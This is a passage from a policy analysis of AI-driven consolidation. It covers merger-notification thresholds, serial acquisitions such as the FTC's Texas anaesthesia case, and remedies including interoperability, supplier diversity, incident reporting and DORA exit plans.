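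In 2001, the US raised the threshold above which companies had to report mergers in advance from $15 million to $50 million. Authorities could still challenge smaller mergers, but they no longer received advance notice of them. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report. Enforcement against the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and the number of exempt mergers between competitors rose sharply. Review had apparently been deterring companies from proposing such mergers.

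That study counted mergers but did not measure harm to customers. *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), Wollmann's later study of dialysis clinics, found that exempt takeovers usually went through even where they removed local competition, and that patients were then more likely to be hospitalized and less likely to survive.

Reporting every deal would not solve the problem, because each one can look harmless. Suppose 20 practices in a city each have 5% of the market, and one buys the others one at a time. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves either an HHI above 1,800 or a merged firm with more than 30% of the market. After five purchases, the buyer has exactly 30% and the HHI is 1,250, so none of the five would trigger the presumption. The sixth would, but by then an authority would have to undo five completed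 mergers to restore the original market. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider a series of deals as a whole, but they can do this only if they know about the series.

The best-known challenge to a completed series of acquisitions concerns anaesthesia in Texas. The private equity firm Welsh Carson created U.S. Anesthesia Partners in 2012, which then bought more than a dozen practices in the state. In September 2023, more than a decade after the buying began, the Federal Trade Commission sued both companies, alleging that the purchases had created a dominant provider and cost Texans tens of millions of dollars more a year.

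In May 2024 a federal judge let the case against the company proceed but dismissed Welsh Carson, which by then held only a minority stake. The judge reasoned that holding such a stake was not a continuing violation. In January 2025 Welsh Carson settled with the Commission, agreeing to limit its role at the company and to give notice of some future anaesthesia deals. An investor who starts an AI roll-up and then sells most of its stake may be similarly hard to hold responsible.

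States can set lower thresholds for reporting mergers. Since 2024, Indiana has required advance notice of many health care mergers involving organisations with at least $10 million in assets. Such a rule would catch more purchases of medical practices but not of accounting firms.

### Remedies by the link they act on

Proposals for dealing with shared suppliers often appear together, but they act on different parts of the argument about AI and consolidation.

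| Remedy | Link it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merger control | From a cost gap to acquisitions | Firms that never merge can still choose the same AI |
| Diversity requirements | Standardising on a few suppliers | Different suppliers can share errors or data centres |
| Interoperability | Lock-in | Large vendors can resist or delay it |
| Exit plans | Lock-in and long outages | A plan may fail if nobody has tested it |
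| Incident reporting | Correlated failures and weak oversight | Nobody reports an error that nobody notices |

Helping small firms adopt AI would narrow the cost gap itself, which none of these measures does. The HITECH Act's payments similarly helped hospitals that were behind in adopting electronic health records.

Interoperability has the best evidence, since even a minimum standard for exchanging records did well in the simulation by Dix and colleagues. For AI, the main issue is whether other companies' tools can access patient records. According to ONC's fact sheet, the HTI-5 proposal would have clarified that the ban on information blocking covers access by autonomous AI systems. The proposal would also have removed exceptions that vendors could misuse to refuse competitors. ONC deferred these changes (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).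 Enforcement of the existing ban has increased somewhat, with officials issuing notices to vendors that break certification rules, according to McDermott's *Information Blocking Archives*.

Diversity requirements are more expensive because firms have to pay for and test a second system. They make the most sense where a single failure could stop a whole market. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are under pressure to use more than one cloud company. For AI models, a useful rule would require firms to show that the second model catches errors the first one makes, not just that it comes from another supplier.

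Incident reporting can reveal problems too rare for any one customer to recognise. If a model misreads one case in 1,000, a hospital with 2,000 cases a year will see about two errors and may attribute them to chance. Reports from 500 such hospitals would contain up to 1,000 errors. DORA already requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). That count doesn't show whether these failures did more damage than the others.

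Exit plans are cheaper than running two systems, and DORA requires them for services that support important functions. Their weakness is that each firm plans alone. Suppose a supplier with 60% of the market fails, and all its customers plan to move to the same rival, which has 20%. The rival would suddenly have to serve four times as many customers. An authority that collected all the plans could see this problem, which a single bank can't see from its own plan.
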